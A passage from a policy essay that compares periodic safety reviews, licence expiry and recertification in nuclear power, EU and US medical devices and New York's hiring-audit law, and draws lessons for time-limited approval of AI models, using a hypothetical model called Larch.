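The review of the common part lets EDF and the regulator study a shared design problem once. Each reactor then has its own review of its condition and site. DS535 allows this split for plants of the same design, as long as the shared part covers only what is similar. A developer that sells one set of weights in several products could similarly test the weights once and review each product's tools, users and safeguards separately.

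The programme has been slow. Nearly five years passed between ASN's position on the scope and its decision on the common part, and the reviews of individual reactors continue until 2031. Tricastin 1, the first reactor reviewed, had its long ten-yearly shutdown in 2019 and received its own permission to continue in August 2023, when it was already more than 40 years old. It kept running in the meantime, as plants under periodic review normally do, and EDF is installing some of the improvements only several years after the shutdown.

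The cost of the review is hard to isolate. EDF estimated in 2020 that its renovation programme for the whole French fleet would cost €49.4 billion between 2014 and 2025. That sum covers the fourth review of the 900 MW reactors, but also work on larger reactors, ordinary replacement of old components and changes after Fukushima. Most of the money goes into rebuilding parts of the plants, and paperwork is a small share. Retesting an AI model is cheap by comparison, but acting on the results may not be. If a review of Larch found its safeguards were no longer good enough, the company might have to retrain it, restrict it or move its customers to another model.

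### What reviews missed

A ten-yearly review can overlook a defect if the reviewers assume it will not occur. In late 2021, during the ten-yearly shutdown of Civaux 1, one of France's newest reactors, inspectors were using ultrasound to check pipes for cracks from thermal fatigue. They found cracks from stress corrosion, which the operator, EDF, had not expected in those pipes. EDF stopped other reactors to check and repair them, and in 2022 its French nuclear output fell to the lowest level in more than 30 years. The case partly supports periodic inspection, since inspectors found the cracks during a scheduled shutdown. But earlier reviews of the fleet had relied on the wrong assumption that stress corrosion would not occur in those pipes.

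Japan introduced ten-yearly safety reviews of its reactors in the 1990s and made them compulsory in 2003. On 7 February 2011 the regulator approved a plan for managing the ageing of Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1, which allowed the reactor to run for another ten years after it reached 40 years of operation that March. On 11 March a tsunami flooded the site, the plant lost almost all its electrical power, and the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

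Ageing was not the main cause. The operator, TEPCO, had prepared the plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 its engineers used a government body's assessment of possible earthquakes off that coast to make a trial calculation, which gave a wave of up to 15.7 metres. TEPCO asked for more study instead of building protection. In 2006 the regulator had ordered a separate re-examination of earthquake safety, which also covered tsunamis, but the work for Fukushima Daiichi was still unfinished when the tsunami hit.

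The IAEA's 2015 report on the Fukushima Daiichi accident found that Japan's rules had not been fully in line with international practice in several areas, including periodic safety reviews and the re-evaluation of hazards. Japan required a review every ten years, and the plant met that requirement, but the most important new evidence about its safety was being discussed outside those reviews. Under DS535, hazard analysis is a separate safety factor, and reviewers should consider how external hazards may change before the next review.

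A fixed review date therefore gives little protection unless the rule also specifies what the review must reconsider. If a developer retested Larch's hacking ability every year but never reconsidered who might use the model in an attack, its records would still look complete. The unfinished re-examination also shows why a review triggered by an event needs a deadline. The regulator had recognised that new knowledge required a reassessment, but the plant kept operating for years while the reassessment was in progress.

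### Japan's limit and its repeated approvals

After the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament limited a reactor's operation to 40 years, with a single extension of up to 20. In 2023 it kept these limits but put the industry ministry in charge of them and let operators exclude certain shutdowns from the count, such as time spent waiting for a safety review under the new standards. A reactor could therefore be running well over 60 years after its start-up.

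In exchange, the nuclear regulator now has to approve a plan for managing ageing before a reactor runs past 30 years, and again at least every ten years after that. The new rules took full effect in June 2025. They use the same interval as a typical periodic review, but each approval works like a licence with an expiry date, because the operator may not continue without a new one.

The regulator's commissioners adopted the scheme by four votes to one. The dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific or technical finding justified the change. He also pointed out that the longer a strict review took, the older the reactor would be when it ran. This second objection applies to any rule that pauses the approval period during a review. If Larch's approval period had been paused for a year-long review, the model would have returned to use with the same time left on its approval,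 but its evidence would have been a year older.

### American licences and the narrow renewal

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can license a reactor for up to 40 years and currently renews licences for 20 years at a time. Twenty-five reactors at 13 plants may now run for 80 years, and 16 of them received that permission in the 18 months to June 2026, according to Joule Post's *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses After 16 Won Approval* (2026). The original 40-year limit came from economic and antitrust considerations, and the NRC states that it was never a technical judgement about how long a reactor can last.

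To renew a licence, the operator has to show that it will manage ageing in components such as the reactor vessel, concrete containment, cables and pipes. The NRC does not reopen most other safety questions at renewal, because it reasons that inspections, new rules and orders deal with those continuously while the plant runs, and that slow ageing is the main thing they might miss.

A periodic review covers 14 subjects and leaves the plant running if nobody acts. The American renewal has a much stronger deadline but covers mainly one subject, the only one in the table above with no counterpart for AI. If a legislature copied the American renewal for released models, Larch's developer could satisfy it by showing that the weights had not changed.

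### Indian Point 2 after its expiry date

An American licence can also remain in force past its end date. If an operator applies for renewal at least five years before that date, the old licence continues until the NRC decides. The NRC's rule on this, which it calls "timely renewal", implements a provision of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US federal agencies make decisions.

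In April 2007, Entergy applied to run Indian Point 2, its reactor on the Hudson River north of New York City, for another 20 years. The licence was due to end at midnight on 28 September 2013, and by that August the NRC knew it would not decide in time. New York state and environmental groups were opposing the renewal, and press coverage at the time suggested the review could take more than another year (WAMC's *NRC Okays Indian Point Two's Operation With Expired License* (2013)).

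The NRC renewed Indian Point 2's licence on 17 September 2018, almost five years after its original end date and more than 11 years after the application (NRC 2018). Indian Point 3 also ran past its original end date, for almost three years, while its application was under review. Part of the delay was unrelated to either reactor, because the NRC could not issue any renewals until it had adopted a new rule on storing spent fuel, which took effect in October 2014. At about that time it had applications for 17 reactors under review, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency.

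The operator still had obligations in the meantime. The NRC's *Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2* (2013), a letter sent almost six weeks before the end date, lists what Entergy had undertaken to do before that date. The company would confirm that it had carried out the measures against ageing that were due by then, and write the renewal programme into the plant's safety documents. It also had to keep reporting relevant changes while the application was pending. The reactor therefore ran under its old licence with many of the new licence's duties already in effect, which is a sensible way to soften an expiry date.

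The plant did not stop on its expiry date, but the need to renew gave the state and the environmental group Riverkeeper a formal occasion to contest the renewal and bargain with Entergy. In January 2017 they reached an agreement with Entergy to close the two reactors by 2024 and 2025, and Entergy changed its application to ask for shorter terms.

Timely renewal is reasonable, because closing a plant suddenly when the regulator was slow would be unfair to the operator and could leave a region short of electricity. But the rule also removes much of the pressure that an expiry date is meant to create, because an operator that has applied on time loses nothing by waiting. The Administrative Procedure Act would probably give a federal licence for AI models the same protection unless Congress wrote an exception. To qualify, a nuclear operator must apply at least five years before expiry, which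 is one eighth of a 40-year licence. For a one-year approval, the same proportion would be about six weeks. If a developer applied at that deadline and the regulator took 18 months to decide, the old approval would stay in force for more than a year after it was due to expire. Reviewers of Europe's medical device certificates, covered in the next section, have also struggled to keep up.

### Longer terms

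American policy is moving towards longer terms and fewer expiry dates. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to reconsider how long renewed licences last and to extend the period "as appropriate based on available technological and safety data". The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (July 2026), quotes this instruction and would lengthen renewals from 20 years to 40. It would also remove the expiry date from early site permits, which approve a location before a company has permission to build there. Licences to manufacture reactors, which now last between 5 and 15 years, would last 40, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). A separate proposal from 2025 would extend reactor design certifications from 15 years to 40, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Design Certifications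 Could Stretch From 15 to 40 Years*.

The NRC argues for the longer renewals on the grounds that most American reactors already operate past 40 years and follow approved programmes for managing ageing. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule opens a way to 100 years of operation, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. The commission expects the whole package, most of which concerns other matters, to save itself and the industry $1.86 billion. As of August, it planned to issue the final rule in December 2026.

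Engineers have decades of data on how reactor steel and concrete behave, and this data may well support a longer licence term. The NRC now reviews renewals much faster than it used to. *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that its 2026 reviews for the Hatch and Robinson plants took 12 months or less, so an operator renewing today is unlikely to wait as long as Entergy did. Faster reviews weaken the case for a longer term, because renewing every 20 years is less of a burden when the review takes a year.

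The original 40-year licence term was easy to extend partly because nobody had chosen it for safety reasons. The same could happen to an AI approval that lasts 12 months only because 12 is a convenient number. Developers would ask for 24 months, and the regulator would have no evidence to justify refusing. If the law tied the period to stated reasons, as DS535 does for its ten years, developers asking for a longer period would have to show that the changes that justified the original one had become slower or less important.

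### Continuous programmes as an alternative

DS535 does not require a periodic review. Some countries prefer programmes that deal with safety issues, significant events and new standards as they arise, and according to the draft, these can achieve the same results if they have enough scope, frequency, depth and rigour. The draft also lists two advantages of such programmes: the operator improves the plant continuously and avoids having to make a large set of changes at once. The American system of inspections and rule changes is the best-known arrangement of this kind.

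Ten-yearly reviews supplement routine reviews and special reviews after major events, which the draft describes together as the primary means of ensuring safety. It adds that the routine and special reviews are generally not comprehensive enough by themselves, which is why operators also do the ten-yearly one. AI safety would also have to rely mostly on event triggers and post-market monitoring, because so much can happen to a released model between scheduled reviews.

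A continuous programme seems to suit hosted models, because developers already watch how people use them, change filters and run new tests between releases, and some publish a log of changes. But the draft DS535 requires any alternative to meet the objectives of a periodic review, which include finding out how far the plant conforms to current standards and whether its safety documents are still valid. Separate fixes may not meet those objectives. Even if the company behind Larch responded promptly to every new jailbreak and recorded each new tool on the day it added it, under the draft it would still have to show that the changes taken together leave the original safety case valid, and somebody would have to decide when it must show this.

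## Medical devices: European certificates that expire and American clearances that do not

European law sets a date by which a medical device manufacturer must show that its product, with all its changes, is still safe. Most devices that carry more than a low risk need a certificate, which can last at most five years. In the United States, permission to sell a device does not expire, and the regulator relies mainly on manufacturers and hospitals to report problems. In December 2025, four and a half years after the current European rules took effect, the European Commission proposed dropping the general five-year limit. Much of the trouble behind that proposal came from a shortage of assessors rather than a weakness in expiry dates themselves.

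### Issuing and renewing a certificate

Medical devices range from sticking plasters and pacemakers to body scanners and apps. The EU regulates them under the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and a similar regulation for in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood), both from 2017. Both regulations sort products into four classes by risk. Above the lowest class, the manufacturer generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products. Most notified bodies are private companies, and the manufacturer pays their fees. With the certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. Software that informs a diagnosis or a treatment usually falls above the lowest class, so an AI program for finding tumours in scans needs a certificate too.

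To renew a certificate, the manufacturer applies for recertification and sends the notified body a summary of what has changed. Under the MDR, the summary must cover every change to the device, including any the manufacturer never notified, as well as experience from its use, new clinical evidence and new standards. It must also cover changes in medical and technical knowledge, such as new treatments, new test methods and findings about comparable devices. Most of these subjects also appear among the IAEA's ten reasons for reviewing a nuclear plant. Even a manufacturer that has not altered its device has to compare it with what doctors and engineers have learned since the last assessment.

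European device law also requires checks between recertifications. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system every year and makes at least one unannounced visit every five years. The manufacturer needs the notified body's approval before changing the device substantially. It must also report serious incidents to the national authority and write periodic safety update reports, which summarise the evidence collected since the device went on sale, the balance of benefits and risks, and how many people use it.

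The unannounced visits are a response to a scandal at the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, its German notified body, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and did not detect the silicone. French authorities discovered it in 2010. Certificates lasted at most five years under the older rules too, but the expiry date gave no protection while the assessor saw only what the manufacturer chose to show. A developer renewing an approval for an AI model could similarly give testers a more cautious version than the one its customers use.

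### One deadline and too few assessors

The MDR took effect on 26 May 2021 and gave existing devices no permanent exemption. Manufacturers had to obtain new certificates and meet stricter demands for clinical evidence, even for products that doctors had used for years. Old certificates could remain valid for a time but were to expire by 26 May 2024 at the latest.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes the initial number of notified bodies as "very low", which created bottlenecks. These bodies had received 8,120 applications under the MDR and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022, according to figures the Commission gave when it proposed a longer transition in January 2023. At that rate, they expected to have issued about 7,000 by the deadline. Earlier in 2022, they had counted 22,793 old certificates that would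 expire by the deadline, 17,095 of them in the last five months.

Spread evenly over five years, 22,793 renewals come to about 1,900 every five months. The load in early 2024 would have been nine times as high. The comparison is rough, because manufacturers were also dropping some products, but it shows how much of the peak came from the single cut-off date. A five-year limit alone would have produced a fairly steady flow of work.

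In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others. The aim was to keep devices that could not get a certificate in time available to patients, according to the Council of the EU's *Council takes action to mitigate risk of medical devices shortage*. To qualify, the manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by that September, and the device had to remain free of unacceptable risks. The law also revived expired certificates under certain conditions.

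As with Indian Point 2, holders kept their old approvals because they had applied in time and the assessors were not ready. The United States already had a general law for such cases, but the EU had to pass an emergency amendment.

A manufacturer also loses the European extension if it significantly changes the device's design or intended purpose. Official guidance allows it to fix bugs and close security holes, but larger improvements require a new certificate first. A company waiting for its certificate therefore has a reason to delay such improvements. If Larch's approval had expired and been extended on similar terms, its developer might put off retraining the model to resist a new kind of attack. A law on AI models would need to state that safety improvements do not end the extension.

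The EU has also extended the transition for diagnostics twice, and the last deadline is now the end of 2029. The European Commission concedes that the repeated extensions were only a short-term solution and could not solve the structural problems. The European Parliament passed a resolution calling for reform in October 2024, and by November nine member states, including France and Germany, had called for it in a joint paper.

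The Commission describes the shortages as a risk. Because the EU extended the deadlines, nobody knows how many devices would have left the market if it had enforced them. Manufacturers also had an interest in predicting shortages, and an unprepared manufacturer benefited from each extension as much as one whose notified body was late. The Commission names both causes of delay but does not say how much each contributed.

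### The proposal to end the five-year limit

The Commission published its proposal on 16 December 2025, together with the results of an evaluation of both regulations. The evaluation found that the regulations were making devices safer and the system more transparent, but at a high and often disproportionate cost. It also found delays in patients' access to devices, according to *Medical devices*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026).

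The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), a staff paper that accompanied the proposal, sets out the case against recertification. It objects that recertification and annual audits apply regardless of the device's risk or the manufacturer's record, and that the work comes in peaks, which take assessors away from new products. It also objects that unannounced audits follow a fixed schedule when they could follow signs of risk. The paper notes that there is no agreed definition of a "substantial" change, so manufacturers cannot predict when they need approval.

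Under the proposal, most certificates would have no end date, and notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews according to risk. The table compares the current and proposed rules, as summarised in the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*.

| Subject | Present rule | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of a certificate | At most five years | No general limit, though the notified body may set one on justified grounds |
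| Reassessment | Recertification before the certificate ends | Periodic reviews and audits according to risk |
| Safety update reports, two highest classes (IIb and III) | Every year | After one year, then every two years unless the balance of benefit and risk changes significantly |
| Safety update reports, class IIa | At least every two years | Only when necessary |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or sooner for a death, a serious deterioration in health or a public health threat | Within 30 days, with the shorter deadlines unchanged |

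Notified bodies could still suspend or withdraw a certificate, restrict what the device may be used for, or, in exceptional cases, set an end date. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* gives the example of a device approved on condition that the manufacturer collects more clinical evidence after release. An expiry date would be sensible in that case because the assessor knows which evidence is missing and can set the date by which it should exist. An AI developer that releases a model before finishing its tests of long unsupervised tasks could receive a short approval for the same reason.

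Periodic review would put the burden of acting on the notified body, which the manufacturer pays. Currently, a notified body that has doubts but no proof can decline to renew a certificate. Under the new rules, it would need to find that the device did not meet the requirements, or at least find grounds for imposing a condition.

Reviews also depend on the information that reaches the reviewer, and the proposal would reduce that information. A regulator can reasonably drop an expiry date because it monitors a product closely, but that argument is weaker if it relaxes the monitoring at the same time. For class IIa devices, which include some diagnostic software, the proposal would remove both the expiry date and the regular safety report. The manufacturer's general duty to monitor its devices and the notified body's reviews would remain.

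Germany, France and Denmark wanted to abolish recertification completely. They estimated that this would save about €227 million a year, according to *MDR-Reform*, a December 2026 statement by the trade association Pharma Deutschland. The Commission's proposal puts the European market for medical technology at about €170 billion in 2024, so the saving equals about 0.13 per cent of sales. The burden could be much heavier for a small manufacturer with one or two specialised products, and small and medium-sized companies make up around 90 per cent of the industry. The estimate does not cover how many dangerous or ineffective devices recertification catches, so it is hard to judge whether recertification is worth its cost.

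### The objections and the position in December 2026

Germany's association of technical inspection companies, TÜV-Verband, supports parts of the reform but objects to reducing independent checks. Its *Medizinprodukte*, also from December 2026, warns of safety gaps and weaker requirements for AI in devices. The association would give lighter checks and lower costs to manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety, instead of lowering the requirements for everyone. Some of its members run notified bodies and earn fees from recertification, so it has an interest in the outcome, although its proposal would reduce some of that work. However, a manufacturer's good record is weaker evidence about a device that differs greatly from its earlier ones. This would often be a problem with AI models, since each new generation can do things the last one could not.

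As a compromise, the European consumer organisation BEUC proposes in *Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) to limit the first certificate to five years and allow an open-ended one only after a positive reassessment. This keeps the strict deadline while assessors know least about the device. It also reduces the later workload, because each device would have to pass only one full renewal.

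Negotiations among the member states took most of 2026. In June they supported the proposal's aims but needed more work to agree on a common position, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*. The European Parliament's public health committee has backed a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

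Health ministers adopted the Council's position on 8 December 2026, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). They did not support abolishing recertification completely, and Pharma Deutschland criticises them for keeping it for high-risk devices. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, which the UK government expected to be adopted in the second quarter of 2027. The five-year limit therefore still applies, and it may remain for high-risk devices.

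Great Britain issues its own certificates, which last up to five years, and its regulator is considering a similar change. But Britain will accept devices with the European CE mark until June 2030, and in early 2026 the government consulted on accepting them indefinitely. If it does, devices whose European certificates have no end date could be sold alongside British-certified devices whose certificates must be renewed at least every five years. A country that wants expiry dates for AI models will have the same problem if it recognises approvals from a country that doesn't set them.

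### Medicines that renew once

EU medicines law already has a version of BEUC's compromise. A new authorisation normally lasts five years. To renew it, the company submits an updated file and the regulator reassesses the balance of benefits and risks. Once renewed, the authorisation has no end date unless the regulator requires a second renewal five years later for safety reasons. A conditional authorisation, which a company can receive for an urgently needed medicine before the evidence is complete, lasts one year at a time.

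The Commission's 2023 proposal for a new pharmaceutical law would give most medicines an authorisation without an end date from the start, though regulators could still impose a five-year limit for safety reasons. Parliament approved the law on 25 November 2026 (Euronews, *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?*, 2026). On 8 December, the European Medicines Agency published guidance on phasing it in.

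The medicines and device proposals thus both set no end date by default and allow a time limit as an exception. Medicines had no comparable crisis of expiring certificates, so a shortage of assessors cannot fully explain the Commission's change of mind. A better explanation is that regulators continuously receive safety reports on a medicine and can restrict it at any time, so a routine renewal after five years may tell them little new. This reasoning applies to an AI model only if someone outside the developer receives comparable information about how the model behaves in use.

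### American clearances and what replaces an end date

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI-enabled devices before sale. Manufacturers usually seek a clearance, which requires them to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. By mid-2025 the FDA's public list contained more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices. A clearance does not expire, so a program cleared in 2016 can still be on sale without anyone having reassessed it as a whole.

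The main trigger for a new review is a change to the device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, for which the manufacturer needs a new clearance. This rule is awkward for makers of AI products, who may want to retrain them several times a year, so in 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to approve changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" in which it describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new clearance, provided the results meet the plan's criteria.

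For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes in brain scans could get permission to retrain it on images from new types of scanner, as long as the retrained program still finds a stated share of strokes in a test set. That permission would not cover changing the program to look for tumours. The European reform contains a similar idea, and the UK government notes that it would apply to any suitable device a notified body assesses, whereas the planned British version covers only software.

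A plan of this kind would suit only those changes to a released model that the developer can foresee and test against a fixed criterion, such as routine updates to Larch's filters. It might cover Larch's browser, but not criminals' growing interest in chatbots, which the developer doesn't control. A plan also does not replace periodic review of the changes' combined effect.

The FDA relies mostly on reports to learn of failures in use. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report too, while individual doctors may do so voluntarily. Manufacturers usually recall defective devices voluntarily, but the FDA can order a recall when there is a reasonable probability of death or serious harm. A recall can mean correcting the product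 or warning its users instead of removing it, as is often the case for software.

Under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency can also require a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device after release. But *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) notes that the FDA has acknowledged that its authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance significantly. The American system is therefore short of staff too, but this does not produce a visible queue, because no product has to wait for an assessment to stay on sale.

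### How much the reports catch

*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviews 429 safety reports about AI-enabled devices. It classifies 108 of them, about a quarter, as possibly related to the AI, and another 148, about a third, as having too little information to tell. A hospital may know that an alarm came late without knowing whether the model, a sensor or the network was at fault. Investigators of an AI model's failures would have the same trouble telling whether the model or the tools around it were at fault, unless the developer had kept detailed records.

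*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Recalls were more common among devices whose manufacturers had reported no clinical validation, meaning a test of the device with patients or their data.

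Only about 6 per cent of the devices were recalled. This could mean that most of them work well or that few people check, and recall data can't distinguish the two. A first reassessment after five years would have come too late for many of the early failures. These failures also suggest that some of the problems were present at release and that a better assessment before authorisation might have found them.

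A hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why reports can miss a poor product. Hundreds of American hospitals used the program, which the software company Epic had developed and the FDA had not reviewed. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published a test on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The program missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital stays. A doctor whose patient develops sepsis without an alert sees a sick patient and has no particular reason to report a software failure. Wong and colleagues found the problem by comparing the predictions with every patient's outcome, including those of patients without an alert.

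An AI model that gives slightly bad advice to millions of people could go unnoticed in the same way. Incident reports are better at revealing dramatic failures. To find a small increase in wrong answers, someone has to check a sample of answers, whether or not a user has complained.

### Revalidation at lengthening intervals

Kev Coleman, of the US health policy group Paragon Health Institute, and Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, propose scheduled testing that would cost the FDA little. The tests would focus on AI devices that may give different outputs for the same input and could meaningfully harm patients. Other devices would stay under the ordinary rules. Coleman and Pencina distinguish two cases among the selected devices.

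In the first, the device's programming is predictable but its outputs may shift as it adapts to new data. Periodic revalidation would run the test data from the manufacturer's original FDA review through the device again, to confirm that the results are still within acceptable limits. Hospitals could add their own test data. Tests would be more frequent at first, to catch unstable products early, and become occasional as the device kept passing.

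The proposal leaves the exact intervals to be worked out. Suppose the first test came after one month and the next three at intervals of three, six and twelve months. A device that passed them all would have four tests in 22 months and then perhaps one a year. Monthly testing would require 22 over the same period. The assessors would spend most of their time on new products, where the early recalls suggest many failures occur.

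The second case is devices whose models are inherently unpredictable, as are most systems that generate text. For these, Coleman and Pencina recommend continuously monitoring results in hospitals. Electronic health records would supply data on wrong outputs, safety events and signs of the model getting worse, including malfunctions that harmed nobody. Hospitals with the same device would pool summary figures in a shared registry. If one hospital's results were much worse than the others', the registry would alert the manufacturer and, where appropriate, the FDA. The cause might be how the hospital's staff used the device or who its patients were.

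The scheme would be voluntary. Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to join because early warnings help them avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and hospitals to join because they also worry about liability. This may work for careful companies, but a manufacturer that suspects its product is poor has the least reason to join. The proposal includes no expiry date that the regulator could use to compel it. Pooled data could also provide evidence for the lawsuits that manufacturers want to avoid.

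Reusing the original test data keeps costs low and is a good way to detect a change in the device. A customer of a hosted model could similarly use a fixed set of questions to detect whether the developer had replaced the weights or altered a filter without saying so. Reused data is poor at detecting changes in the world, since an unchanged model will keep passing the same test. A developer could also tune the product to a test it already knows. Revalidation of an AI model would therefore need some new questions each time, and the lengthening interval between tests should return to its initial length whenever the developer adds a major tool or an important new attack appears.

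The United States also faces pressure to reduce review before release. In December 2025 the FDA opened for public comment a petition to exempt some types of radiology AI from premarket review. Exempting them would make it more important to detect failures in use, and existing reports do not reliably reveal them.

### What the shortage explains

The European experience is weaker evidence against expiry dates than it first appears. The crisis of 2022 and 2023 arose mostly because devices needed their first certificates under a new, stricter law, and thousands of old certificates were due to end by the same day. The five-year limit had existed for decades under the earlier rules. An EU law that required periodic reviews of all those devices by May 2024, without expiry dates, would have needed just as many assessors, but devices still waiting for review would have stayed on sale.

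Staying on sale is usually the better outcome for a heart valve with no good substitute, which is why the EU gave way each time. Its deadline was not credible, because enforcing it would have hurt patients more than manufacturers. Many users of an AI model could switch to a competitor within days, so a regulator could enforce an expiry date against Larch with less harm. An expiry date would be less credible for a model on which hospitals, public services or a large part of the software industry had come to depend, because its developer would know if the regulator could not tolerate switching it off.

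Some of the criticism would remain even with plenty of assessors, because assessing a simple product with a long safe history as often as a novel implant wastes effort. In its medicines reform, the EU is dropping routine renewals even though no queue forced it to. The ministers' position of 8 December would similarly relax the rule in general but keep recertification for high-risk devices. A similar approach to AI would reserve expiry dates for the most capable models, or for uses in which a failure could do severe harm.

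There are far fewer such models than medical devices, but assessing one takes more specialised work. The six reviewers of the Gemini safety case spent three months on a single kind of risk, which is a year and a half of work for one person if they worked on it full time. At that rate, renewing forty models every year would take 60 full-time reviewers for that risk alone, and more to cover hacking, biological weapons and the safeguards. Many of the people who can do this work are employed by the developers whose models they would have to assess.

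A legislature can avoid the worst of Europe's backlog by counting each model's approval period from its own release date, instead of requiring every existing model to get its first approval by the same day. It can also start with a small group of models and add others once there are enough assessors. Some assessments will still be late. When that happens, the law should extend the approval for a short fixed period, under extra monitoring, if the developer applied on time with a complete file, and let it expire if the developer applied late.

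## AI rules that already set an expiry date: New York's hiring audits and EU certificates

New York City and the EU have both written expiry dates into laws on AI. In New York, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The EU's AI Act limits certificates for high-risk AI systems to four or five years, but the requirements they cover do not apply until December 2027. New York has enforced its law since 2023, so it provides better evidence of what employers do when an assessment expires. Compliance looks poor, though little of that is due to the one-year limit.

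### What the New York law requires

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people who apply for a job or promotion. New York City passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Employers must have the tool audited, even though most rent it from a vendor. A vendor may arrange an audit and share it with its customers, but an employer that uses the tool without a valid audit is still liable (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped to develop the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The city does not approve auditors.

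The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool favours different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 male job applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate, which gives 1 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

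American regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires a new measurement every year but sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 can therefore keep using it under this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The employer must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website, with the audit's date, the source of the data, the numbers of applicants, the rates and the ratios. It must also give the date it began using the tool, and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The statute (AGORA's copy, *NYC Local Law 144*) sets penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so an employer that used a tool without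 one for a year could owe roughly $547,000.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might, and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results are more informative about professional jobs than about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

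The 95 per cent of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no hiring tool, and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs. The city's rules give employers plenty of room to decide this, because they cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere, so the law changed some behaviour.

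The audits that employers published in 2023 looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report containing ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Employers have a good reason to withhold low ratios, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency sue them. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise employers to break the city's rule because that is less risky than publishing.

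Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, in 44 reports, published by early November 2024. In this larger set, 53 per cent included at least one ratio below 0.8. Many of the other ratios were uncertain because applicants had not stated their race or sex, which was a problem in 83 per cent of the audits.

In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 0.33, and their impact ratio 0.67. If the tool advanced all 20, the rate would be 60 ÷ 120, or 0.5, and the ratio 1. The published ratio would be 0.8 in either case. Using the first, extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the share was 28 per cent.

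### What happened when the first audits expired

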